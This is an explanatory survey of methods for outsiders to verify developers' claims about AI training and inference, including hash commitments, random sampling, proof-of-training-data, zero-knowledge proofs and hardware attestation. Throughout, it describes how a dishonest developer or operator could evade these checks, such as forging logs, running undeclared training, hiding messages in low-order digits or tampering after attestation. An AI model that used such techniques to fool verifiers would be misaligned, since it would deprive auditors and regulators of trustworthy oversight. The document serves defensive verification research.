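# How outsiders can verify claims about the training and behaviour of AI models

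## What does it take for an outsider to verify a claim about an AI model?

AI verification means checking whether a specific claim about an AI system is true without simply trusting whoever made the claim. It differs from evaluation, which measures or describes a system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction and treats an audit as a combination of the two. Most of the claims concern AI models. A model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on data. The developer usually keeps the weights, data and code inside the company, along with most of the evidence for its claims about them.

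A developer's claim that a model was not trained on a particular dataset is false if any stage of training used any of that data, even a short final stage after the main run. A claim that a training run used less than a given amount of computing is false if the total exceeds that amount, wherever the developer did the computing. A claim that a model passed a test is false if the score was too low or came from a different model. A claim that a particular model answered a user's request is false if the company quietly sent the request to a smaller or more heavily compressed model, which costs less to run.

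Even these claims need to be more precise before anyone can check them. For example, they need to specify whether a translation of the dataset counts as the dataset. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, an early statement of this research programme, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) asked developers for roughly this kind of claim, one precise enough that evidence could show it to be false. They granted that some important claims can't be checked this way. Their examples of what developers say include a promise not to build or sell systems meant to cause harm, and it is hard to see what record would settle whether harm was intended.

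### Two parties and their secrets

The prover, usually the developer or the operator of the hardware, makes a claim and must supply evidence for it. The verifier is the outsider who checks the claim, such as an auditor, a regulator, a user, or perhaps a foreign state. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) assumes that the prover will break a rule only if it can still appear compliant. Such a prover cooperates with inspectors, because refusing would look like guilt, and cheats where they cannot check.

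Much of the difficulty is that the developer and the tester each have something to keep secret. The developer will not hand over the weights, because they represent an enormous investment and anyone with a copy can run the model. If the tester hands over the questions, the developer can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score then measures memory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that sending the questions through the developer's ordinary interface shows them to the developer in plain text, and that contracts or promises not to keep logs still require the tester to trust the developer. It cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test material in the training of roughly half of 31 models. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) points out that some questions are also dangerous in themselves, since a test of what a model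 knows about biological weapons may have to contain some of that knowledge.

When a claim is about training, the verifier has less to keep secret than the developer because it has no test questions. At first, though, it still withholds which records it will check.

### Fixing the record, then checking it

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file changes the string completely, and for a well-designed function nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same string. So a developer can publish the hash of its training log, which cryptographers call a commitment, and keep the log private. If the developer later gives the log to a regulator, the regulator can hash it and check that the strings match. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes that the organisers of an AI exam use the same method and publish the hash of an encrypted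 archive of the tasks, so that anyone can later confirm that nobody altered them.

A hash alone doesn't hide a message that is easy to guess. If the message is either "yes" or "no", an outsider can hash both words and see which one matches. To prevent this, the prover attaches a random string r to the message m before hashing, and discloses both later. *IMMACULATE* (2026) writes the resulting hash as c = Hash(m‖r).

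Often the verifier wants to see one record out of a million and the prover wants to keep the rest private. A Merkle tree allows both. The prover hashes every record, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash is left, which it publishes. To open one record, the prover sends that record and about twenty hashes along the path to the top, and the verifier recomputes the path and checks that the result matches the published hash. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) applies the method to a model's weights and to the trace of a computation, so the prover opens only the positions the verifier picks.

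A developer can commit to a fabricated log as easily as to an honest one, since the commitment only prevents it from changing the log later without being caught. A random challenge may expose the fabrication. After the developer has committed, the verifier draws record numbers at random, say 4,117 and 90,352, and asks for those records. A developer who knew the numbers beforehand could have made sure that just those records would pass inspection.

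One way to check a record of training is to do the work again, which is called re-execution. Suppose a developer records that it started from weights A, trained on a particular batch of data and ended with weights B. The verifier starts from A, trains on the same batch and checks whether the result is B. Re-executing everything is impractical. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) notes that a government verifier would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. Re-executing a sample is affordable, but it still requires loading the secret weights and data somewhere safe. One candidate is a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter.

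A zero-knowledge proof avoids both the rerun and the disclosure. In the textbook illustration, a prover wants to convince a colour-blind verifier that two otherwise identical balls, one red and one green, differ in colour, without telling her which is which. She holds the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again, and he says whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, he could only guess, and his chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince her that the colours differ, but she still doesn't know which ball is red.

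Three properties define such a proof, and *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) gives the standard formal versions. Completeness means that if the statement is true and both parties follow the procedure, the verifier will almost certainly accept. Soundness means that if the statement is false, no cheating prover can get it past the verifier except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement, in the precise sense that she could have produced an indistinguishable record of the exchange by herself. (In the game with the balls she could: she did the swapping, so she knew every right answer already.)

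The prover rewrites the AI model's arithmetic as a very long list of equations and proves that it knows values, including the secret weights, that satisfy them all. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), checking such a proof usually takes milliseconds to seconds. Making one takes much longer. One system needs close to 15 minutes on a single data-centre chip to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). The vendor Attestable reports proving 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model. That is about twenty times faster per token, though on a newer chip, so proving times may be falling quickly.

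### How many records to check

Suppose a fraction f of the records in a log is false and the verifier checks k of them at random. Each check misses with probability 1 − f, all k of them miss with probability (1 − f)^k, and so the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 1% and k = 300, 0.99^300 is about 0.05, so the verifier catches the prover about 95% of the time. The formula does not depend on the size of the log, so 300 checks are as effective on ten million records as on a hundred thousand. This is why sampling is so attractive for AI, where the logs are huge.

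The number of checks needed depends on what fraction of the log the prover has to falsify. For a 95% chance of catching a false record, the verifier needs only 29 checks if a tenth of the records are false, but about 3,000 if one in a thousand is. If the prover needs to falsify only one record in a million, 300 checks have about a 0.03% chance of including a false one. Sampling therefore suits the claim about computing much better than the claim about the dataset, because a developer that used twice its permitted computing has many records to falsify, whereas a small forbidden dataset might take up only a tiny part of a long run.

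Shavit works out a fuller version for inspecting chips rather than records. Each chip occasionally saves a hash of the weights in its memory, and the inspector needs to find one chip that saved a hash during a forbidden run. The false fraction becomes the share of the owner's chips that took part in the run, multiplied by the chance that a given chip saved a hash in the period. If the owner has 100,000 chips, a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 model) within a month would take about 24,000 inspections a year. A projected run about 400 times larger would take only 60.

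Sampling works only under two conditions. First, the prover must fix the records before the sampling begins. Otherwise it can wait to learn which records the verifier wants and prepare only those honestly, and the formula no longer applies. Second, the records must cover all the work. Three hundred checks of an honest log could all pass even if the prover did a second run on chips missing from the log. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats checking the declared uses of computing and ruling out undeclared ones as separate tasks.

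The formula also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If a check exposes a false record only half the time, the 95% in the example drops to about 78%. This is a practical problem for re-execution, because an honest rerun on real chips does not always reproduce the original numbers.

### Why the same computation can give different numbers

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed count of significant digits and rounds off the rest. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, and the last 3.4 is gone. Since the rounding happens at every addition, the order of the additions matters. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* has a neat example, in which 1e20 stands for a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

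(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

A model's answer depends on an enormous number of such sums, and the chip splits each one into pieces that it works on in parallel. The split depends on the software, the type of chip and how many other users' requests the chip is handling in the same batch. Different generations of Nvidia chips also round differently inside their matrix units, and according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), Nvidia has not officially documented these differences.

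The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two words the model chooses, and everything after that word may change too. Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model always choosing its most probable next token, and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The main cause was the varying batch size. When the lab used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, these routines increased the time for a job from the default 26 seconds to 42.

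A verifier can allow for such noise by accepting answers that are close enough, but the prover can then cheat within that margin. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) mentions that the prover could hide messages in the low-order digits or add unreported work to a batch. Cankaya found that the margin is mostly unnecessary. On unmodified software, repeated runs matched to the last bit when they used the same type of chip, software versions, number format, batch size and way of dividing the model among chips. Only a few routines were truly random, because they add partial sums in whatever order they arrive. Most of the conditions for a match stay constant while a model is in service, so the prover only has to log the batch size as well, one whole number per step. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicts, bit for bit,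 what four types of Nvidia chip will produce, so the verifier does not need to own the same chips.

The demonstration covers inference (running a trained model to produce an answer), and the only complete model in the emulation was a small one. Training is harder because one of its common routines runs markedly slower without the order-dependent additions. *DiFR* (2025) predicts that statistical tolerance will remain necessary where providers mix chip types and use custom software. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because exact matching requires the prover to disclose its setup in detail. Without that disclosure, a verifier still has to judge whether two answers are close enough.

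### Integrity, truth and safety

If every check succeeds, the verifier has good evidence of integrity, meaning that a particular program produced a particular output from particular inputs. Whether the claim is true and whether the model is safe are separate questions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from outside AI. A trustworthy computer can show that a program fetched its weather report from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York.

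For each of the four claims, a check can succeed without establishing the claim. A training log may pass every re-execution even though a file labelled "licensed news" contains the disputed dataset, because re-execution shows that the developer used the file but not where its contents came from. A zero-knowledge proof may establish that certain weights scored 92 out of 100 on certain questions, but the company's claim that its model passed the test still fails if it sells a model with different weights. Xia and colleagues note that a valid proof certifies the relation that someone wrote into the equations. The proof therefore doesn't establish the model's identity if the equations leave it out.

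Verifying a claim about a model does not establish that the model is safe. Baker and colleagues note that even after a verifier has confirmed that a run stayed under a limit, or that a model scored below some threshold on a test for dangerous abilities, someone must still work out whether the limit or the test addresses the danger. That question is about the rule itself, so cryptography cannot answer it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that even developers find many properties of their most capable models difficult to verify directly, because the techniques for reading a model's inner workings are not yet good enough. A false claim also does not show that a model is dangerous, since a developer can lie about a harmless one.

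### Since 2020

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* sorted its tools into institutions, software and hardware, and much of the paper was a list of things to build or try. It recommended adding security features to AI chips, for example, and having at least one laboratory measure in great detail the computing power used for a single project.

The hardware for verification has improved a lot. Harack notes that Nvidia's recent data-centre chips support enclaves, and in November 2026 Trask and colleagues reported running a closed benchmark against a proprietary Google DeepMind model without either side revealing its secrets to the other. Cryptographic proofs have also improved, but they started further behind. In 2023 Shavit ruled them out for checking large training runs because they were so inefficient. Xia and colleagues now describe proofs of single fine-tuning steps (small adjustments to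 a trained model) for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but each proof takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself, so proofs are still too inefficient for full training runs.

Institutions have moved more slowly. Six years after an earlier paper with the same lead author, Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access, so they could send a model inputs and see its outputs but nothing more. They propose four levels of assurance for audits, the highest of which would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons.

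## Can a developer prove how a model was trained?

Nobody can work out a model's training history from its weights. Training condenses a huge amount of data into a fixed set of numbers, and different data can produce the same numbers. If a toy model's only weight is the average of its training data, a weight of 3 could have come from 2 and 4, 1 and 5, or countless other sets. A real model has billions of weights and keeps more traces of its data. It may reproduce a passage that appeared often in training. But the developer may also have used many passages that the model can't reproduce, and the model may have learned a famous paragraph from a quotation in another source.

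The developer needs evidence from the training itself, and has to plan to collect it before the run begins. Training proceeds in steps, each on a batch of data. In each step, the chips run the model on the batch, measure how badly it predicted (the loss), calculate how each weight should change to reduce the loss, and change all the weights slightly. A large run repeats this many thousands of times. Developers routinely save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the run, and the earliest scheme for proving how a model was made relied on them.

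### Proof-of-learning

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed that scheme, proof-of-learning, in 2021 with ownership disputes in mind. If two companies claim the same model, the one that trained it should be able to prove that it did. As *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* describes it, the prover hands over the series of checkpoints that led to the final weights. The verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, reruns the training between each pair and checks whether the result is close to the later checkpoint, allowing for rounding noise.

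The scheme's central guarantee was that nobody could produce a passing record with less computing than the original training took. By 2022 several groups had broken it with false records that passed the checks. The attacks worked because the verifier had only enough computing power to re-execute a small part of the run, and the prover had too much freedom over what went into the record. Even without these attacks, proof-of-learning could not have shown a regulator whether a developer had trained on data it wasn't supposed to have, because it tested only how much work the prover did.

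### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud therefore set a harder goal in 2023, which they called proof-of-training-data. The prover trains on a dataset D* and ends with weights W*. It then gives the verifier a transcript containing the data D that it says it used, the settings needed to repeat the run, and the checkpoints. A valid protocol has to meet two conditions:

- If the transcript is honest, the verifier accepts it with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
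- If D differs from D*, the verifier rejects the transcript with probability at least 1 − δ₂, whatever feasible method the prover used to forge it.

Both error rates, δ₁ and δ₂, may be at most one half.

They acknowledge that their own protocol falls short of this definition. A verifier that uses much less computation than the developer did will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few items. And no one understands neural networks well enough to prove that every possible forgery would fail. Instead, they collected the known ways of cheating, including all the published attacks on proof-of-learning, and built defences against each.

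One defence takes away the prover's freedom to choose a convenient starting point. Training normally begins from random weights and takes the data in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. In this protocol the prover has to compute the seed from the data. It hashes every item d₁, d₂ and so on, joins the hashes together, adds a random number r of its own, and hashes the result:

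s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r)

If the prover alters one character in one document, it gets a different seed, which changes the initial weights and the order of the training data. The prover has to settle the data before it knows the order, so it can't tailor the data to steer the weights towards a target. The argument that only one dataset will then fit the record is informal. It assumes that runs with different random starts end with weights that are far apart. Experiments have found this for large neural networks, but it is false for the simplest models, where every start leads to almost the same final weights.

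The verifier still has to check that the checkpoints really came from this data in this order. For that, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud use a quirk of training that they believed nobody had documented. Just after a model has trained on a passage, it predicts that passage unusually well, and the advantage then fades. They measure it as

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out data) − (loss on d)

where d is a training item, W is a checkpoint, and the held-out data are items on which the model never trained. The better the model predicts d, the lower the loss and the higher M. In an honest record, M jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. A made-up checkpoint shows no such jump.

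This test takes little compute because the verifier only has to run the model, not train it. In the experiments, the verifier sampled 1% of the data and measured the loss about four times for each sampled item. Each measurement takes about a third as much compute as training on the item, so the test uses 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3%, of the compute of the original run. Re-executing segments that look suspicious would add to this.

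They trained a version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, with 124 million parameters, or weights, on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined three public Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The jump appeared in all four models and was clearer in the larger ones. It weakened towards the end of training, when the weights change less at each step, and became hard to see in the 70-million model but was still clear in the 1-billion model. This is encouraging for larger models, but the largest one tested is tiny by current standards.

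The test is best at exposing a developer that claims to have trained on data it skipped, such as safety examples. The verifier finds the level of memorisation that a tenth of held-out items fall below. If the model trained on a whole segment of data, hardly any of the segment's items will fall below that level. Skipped items should fall below it as often as held-out ones, so if 4% of the segment's items do, the developer skipped at most about 40% of the segment (4% ÷ 10%). In the GPT-2 experiments, this estimate separated segments used in full from ones with as little as 5% of the data skipped.

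Secretly added data is much harder to find. A verifier who doesn't know about a document can't test whether the model has memorised it, and the memorisation test showed nothing unusual even when the prover had added 50% more data to a segment. But extra training moves the weights further, so the distance between two checkpoints was suspiciously large. This distance also revealed a 5% addition of computer code, which differs from the web text in the rest of the run. However, 5% of a segment was still about 25 million tokens, nearly 200 times the length of a 100,000-word book.

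Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. It also can't handle reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the data don't yet exist when the prover has to compute the seed. The method also exposes the data, weights and code to the verifier. They suggest that the prover could limit this exposure by handing over hashes and supplying the originals only inside a secure computing cluster, but they leave solving this problem to others.

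### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training would remove both the sampling and the disclosure. The developer commits to its dataset and initial weights, and proves four things about every step:

- The batch came from the committed dataset.
- The forward pass, which makes the predictions, used the weights with which the previous step ended.
- The backward pass correctly calculated the gradient g, a list of how the loss changes with each weight.
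- The new weights follow from the old ones by the declared rule. In the simplest case this is wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηgₜ, where η is a number called the learning rate.

A proof of inference covers only the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which roughly triples the arithmetic, but the amount of data is a bigger problem. Inference with a 13-billion-parameter model has been proved at a rate of 15 minutes per 2,048 tokens. At that rate, a single chip would take about 120 years to prove just the forward passes for 8.8 billion tokens, the number used in the small GPT-2 experiment.

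Some operations are also awkward to prove. Proof systems handle addition and multiplication well, but neural networks constantly make comparisons too. For example, a common operation called ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and the backward pass depends on the same choice. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) introduced a special proof for ReLU in both the forward and backward passes, and a way to combine the proofs for different layers and steps without following the order of training. The system generates proofs in less than a second per batch for an eight-layer network with just over 10 million parameters.

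According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), most early papers on proofs of training dealt with simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees. Two systems for machine learning as a cloud service proved only a random sample of the training steps, so false steps outside the sample could go undetected.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system for producing one compact proof of an entire training run. The proof made after each step also confirms the previous proof, so the latest one covers all the steps so far. It is 1.36 megabytes and a verifier can check it in 103 milliseconds, however long the training run is. Generating the proofs is much slower. For VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters, the prover needs 22 minutes per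 step, and each step covers only 16 images. A single pass through 50,000 images would take about 48 days.

Kaizen's 22 minutes and zkDL's one second are hard to compare, although the networks have about the same number of parameters. Kaizen also folds each proof into the next, which adds work. Kaizen's network, VGG-11, applies each weight at many places in an image, so it does far more arithmetic than its parameter count suggests.

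VeriLoRA can handle models with 13 billion parameters because it only proves a kind of fine-tuning called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) gives its proving time as about 250 seconds per step on one Nvidia A100 chip. At that rate, a short fine-tuning job of 1,000 steps would take nearly three days to prove. The paper also cites an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proofs would multiply the cost of full frontier training by about 500,000.

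They also object that the proofs from these systems concern a slightly different computation from the one the chips did. The proofs use exact arithmetic, so the developer has to convert the model's floating-point numbers into a fixed-point form, with a set number of digits after the point. The difference may not matter much for a single answer, but they argue that it matters for training, because the developer is claiming that a particular sequence of operations took place.

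### A plan for frontier runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove only a random sample of the floating-point operations themselves. Before training, the developer would publish a hash that combines the hashes of the dataset, the initial weights and a private description of the training procedure. At every training step, the chips would hash some of the intermediate numbers in every layer, and the developer would publish these hashes as it went.

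The developer could publish hashes of invented numbers, so the plan adds a device that the auditor controls. It would sit on the network cables and record hashes of the traffic between machines, and the developer's account of each step would have to match those hashes.

The developer would produce three kinds of proof. One of these, the genesis proof, ties the published description to real computation. The auditor picks random items from the committed dataset, and the developer performs one complete training step on them and proves that the step followed the description.

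The developer produces step proofs later, whenever the auditor challenges a step. It repeats the step from stored weights and proves that randomly chosen numbers in it are correct. Most of the work in a step is multiplying large matrices, and the auditor would check 4,605 entries of a product instead of all of them. If at least 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of every check passing would be only about one in 10²⁰. A change to a handful of entries could still go undetected.

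The third kind, which the paper calls an ex-ante attestation, shows at each step that the training so far complies with a policy. If the developer promises to stay below a limit on computing, for example, each proof adds the computing for the current step to a total and shows that the total is still under the limit. The developer could make similar promises about the number of steps or the type of training. However, the total includes only declared steps, so the limit doesn't cover a second run that the developer keeps out of the record.

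All the costs are estimates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the developer would spend an extra 2–10% of the training cost, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run of a 405-billion-parameter model. Most of this comes from making the chips add numbers in a fixed order, so that a repeated step gives identical results. They base that part on an overhead of 1.6–8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. For one common way of dividing a larger model among chips, existing fixed-order methods cut communication speed by 64–89%, and the researchers assume that someone will write a better one.

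They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, which would mean mid-2029, and they list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, and they say failure there would force them to redesign the protocol. They write that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with a million parameters or more. Kaizen and zkDL both did so for models with about ten million parameters, so the claim can only be right for proofs of native floating-point arithmetic.

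The plan's limited scope is a more serious problem. It covers the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It leaves out mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights at a time, as well as reinforcement learning and training spread over several data centres. The first two are increasingly important at the frontier, according to the paper. I doubt the missing parts would be minor additions, because reinforcement learning generates its data during training, so the developer cannot commit to the dataset at the start, as the plan assumes.

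### Cheaper evidence, with more trust

Three designs from 2026 need far less computation, because the outsider agrees to trust some hardware or an organisation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with a customer who sends data to a cloud company and pays it to fine-tune a model whose weights stay secret. Its system, AFTune, divides the job into a grid of blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. The company hashes the numbers at the edges of every block and sends the hashes to the customer during training. Afterwards the customer picks some blocks, and a secure enclave on the company's premises reruns them and reports whether the results match the hashes. The enclave never has to hold the whole model.

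AFTune lengthened training by 11–28% for a 14-billion-parameter model and by 18–36% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The company also had to store between 131 and 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, so a job with 100,000 examples would need roughly 6 to 15 terabytes. How well the checks work depends on how many blocks the cheating touches. Jin and colleagues calculated these chances for the smaller model:

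| What the company does | What the customer checks | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half the steps | 5% of all blocks | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5% of all blocks | 87.3% |
| Replaces 10% of the examples | 20% of all blocks | 35.9% |
| Replaces 10% of the examples | 10% of the blocks where data enters | 97.8% |
| Alters 10% of the parameters at one step | 50% of all blocks | 50.0% |

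The customer has to trust the enclave, but knows exactly what data should be there, having supplied it. A regulator usually lacks this advantage. AFTune's evidence also starts from a published hash of the company's base model, so it doesn't show how the company trained that model.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) runs the training itself inside an enclave that spans an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 chip. The hardware signs a statement that a particular program produced a given output from given inputs, with a hash in place of each secret item. These statements can form a chain, with one covering data preparation, the next covering training and another covering a test of the finished model.

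Large datasets stay on an ordinary disk, where the machine's operator could tamper with them, so the enclave has to hash each record as it reads it. Training reads records in random order, so an ordinary running hash would differ each time. PAL\*M instead turns each record and its position number into a large number and multiplies these numbers together. The product is the same in any reading order, just as 3 × 5 × 7 equals 7 × 3 × 5, but it changes if a record is altered or swapped.

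The multiplication takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record whatever the task. This adds little to training time, which rose from 401 to 425 minutes for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and by about 2% or less for fine-tuning jobs on models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Calculating statistics about a dataset takes much less computation, so the relative increase was larger, from 332 to 577 minutes, or 74%. (The paper's figure of 42.5% is the extra time as a share of the new total.) All these comparisons start from a machine already running an enclave, so they exclude the overhead of the enclave itself.

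Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that the Intel and Nvidia hardware is trustworthy, and they exclude physical attacks and leaks through side channels such as timing. They also leave training across many machines to future work, so their approach can't yet be used for frontier training runs.

In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a training platform that an independent organisation could operate without enclaves. A developer uploads its data, model and settings. The platform then trains the model and issues a signed bill of materials, which lists the inputs, software and outputs, with a hash of each file. Producing the list took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training took 13 seconds or almost four minutes.

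The platform adds little overhead, but it supports only a few approved kinds of TensorFlow job. Developers can't run their own code on it, because they might use that code to falsify the record. The outsider has to trust the operator, its software and its signing key. The developer has to give the operator its data and model, which a frontier developer is unlikely to agree to. The platform also can't detect poisoned or biased examples in a correctly formatted dataset.

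### "No other data was used"

Suppose a newspaper wants proof that a model was never trained on its archive. A complete proof of training could provide this for the declared run. If it covered every step from the random initial weights to the final ones, the final weights would follow from the committed dataset alone. The developer couldn't have added an extra batch, because that would have changed the weights and broken the chain of steps.

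A developer can prove how a model was trained only if the proof covers every step, and no affordable method does that for a large model. A customer using AFTune can check every block, and PAL\*M uses hardware to attest to a whole job, but both depend on trusted hardware and have worked only on small runs or fine-tuning. If a verifier checks only a sample of the run, its chance of finding one extra batch is about equal to the share it checks.

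The archive could also be inside the committed dataset under another name. Comparing hashes would find only exact copies. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier on a random sample of the dataset and proving an upper limit on the share of the dataset that it would flag. But such a limit is weak evidence that the archive is absent. If the classifier never errs and flags nothing in a sample of 3,000 documents, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the dataset comes from the archive. A dataset of a billion documents could still contain almost a million articles from the archive.

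Searching the whole dataset would be better, and an enclave could run the search and sign the result. PAL\*M computed statistics over the full BookCorpus collection of books in under ten hours, so a search looks manageable for datasets of that size. Someone still has to decide what counts as a match. A program that recognises copied paragraphs may miss a translation or a reworded summary.

Text written by another AI model is even harder to check. If that model trained on the archive, some of what it learned could pass into the new model even if no sentence from the archive appears in the new model's training data. To rule this out, the newspaper would need the training history of the other model, of any model that supplied data to it, and of any base model on which the developer built. Where these histories are missing, the newspaper has to rely on contracts, purchase records, internal logs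 and interviews with staff, none of which is proof.

The developer could also train the model outside the declared run, by briefly fine-tuning the proven weights on the archive and releasing the result. Accounting for all the computing in its data centres would be a poor way to detect this, because the fine-tuning needs so little. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, one pass over a 100,000-word book with an 8-billion-parameter model takes well under a minute on a current data-centre chip. It would be easier to check that the model answering users has exactly the weights the proof covers.

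That check would be enough for a claim about one model. If the developer claims it has never trained any model on the archive, the newspaper would need to know about every training run on every chip the developer could use, including rented ones. Even a run of less than a minute would make the claim false.

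## What does hardware attestation prove, and whom must the outsider trust?

AFTune and PAL\*M, two of the lower-overhead schemes for proving how a model was trained, depend on a secure enclave. An enclave is useful to outsiders only if they can check remotely that it is genuine and what software it is running. They do this through attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about the software it has loaded and the outsider checks that statement before relying on the machine.

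### From a fused key to a signed report

The procedure depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip in the factory. The chip derives a private key from them. Only the holder of a private key can produce its signatures, but anyone can check them with the matching public key. The manufacturer issues a certificate for each chip's public key, so a valid signature shows that a genuine chip produced it. Trask and colleagues point out that a valid signature no longer shows this if the secrets leak or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to sign certificates.

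When the machine starts, it loads its software in layers, beginning with the firmware (the low-level code that gets the machine going), then the operating system, then the application. Each layer records a hash of the next, called a measurement, before handing control to it. An altered operating system could supply a false hash of itself once it was running, but by then the firmware has already recorded the real one.

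The verifier now sends the machine a new random number, called a nonce. The machine puts the nonce and the measurements into a report and signs it. Without the nonce, a dishonest operator could save a report from when the machine was running the right software and send it again later. The report also contains a public key that the enclave generated at startup. The verifier uses that key to set up an encrypted connection, so the operator can't present a report from one machine and receive the verifier's data on another.

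Finally, the verifier checks the certificates, the signature and the nonce, and compares every measurement with its expected value. If any check fails, the verifier sends no data.

Most AI arithmetic runs on graphics processors, or GPUs, which need their own attestation. Nvidia leaves many details of its system undocumented, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces them together from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted traffic. On the H100, a chain of five certificates leads from the individual GPU to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, because a tampered driver could supply a false one, and checks with an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the other certificates. The GPU's report has room for 64 measurements, which the verifier compares with reference values downloaded from Nvidia.

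### What a matching hash tells the verifier

Suppose an auditor asks an enclave for a report every morning and always gets the same measurement, 7f3a. The auditor knows that the software hasn't changed, but not what it does. It could be copying the auditor's test questions to the developer.

Even when the source code is published, the auditor must check that the file the enclave loaded was built from it. Two builds of the same source often differ, for example because the build tool writes the time into the file. The auditor's own build would then have a different hash, and the auditor couldn't tell whether the cause was a harmless timestamp or a hidden back door. A reproducible build removes these accidental differences, so everyone who builds the same source gets exactly the same file. If the auditor builds the published code and gets the hash 7f3a, it knows that the enclave loaded that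 code. The auditor can also leave the rebuilding to others. Trask and colleagues note that a single honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

An auditor still has to read the source code to check that nobody can alter the software after attestation. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, attestation typically happens once, at startup. If an enclave allows remote logins, an administrator could log in and change the program after it has passed.

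Intel and AMD keep the lowest-level code of their processors closed, so nobody else can rebuild it to check it. Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable because the verifier already depends on the same company's signature. They add that every customer gets identical code, so an operator can't give one target a special version, and that a verifier can reject versions that are too old. Most of Nvidia's confidential-computing code is closed as well. Higher layers can also be hard to check. In the Gemini pilot, outsiders couldn't independently reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system.

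### Joining the processor to the GPU

Nvidia's GPUs need a confidential virtual machine on the main processor to form an enclave. Intel's technology for this is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. A virtual machine is a software-defined computer that shares a physical one with others. The processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory with a key that the operator's software never has.

After attestation, data still travels between the virtual machine and the GPU over a connection that the operator can watch. The two sides therefore establish a shared secret when the system starts and derive encryption keys from it. To send data, one side encrypts it and leaves it in unprotected memory, and the other side collects and decrypts it. The data is unencrypted inside the GPU, where a firewall keeps the operator's software out.

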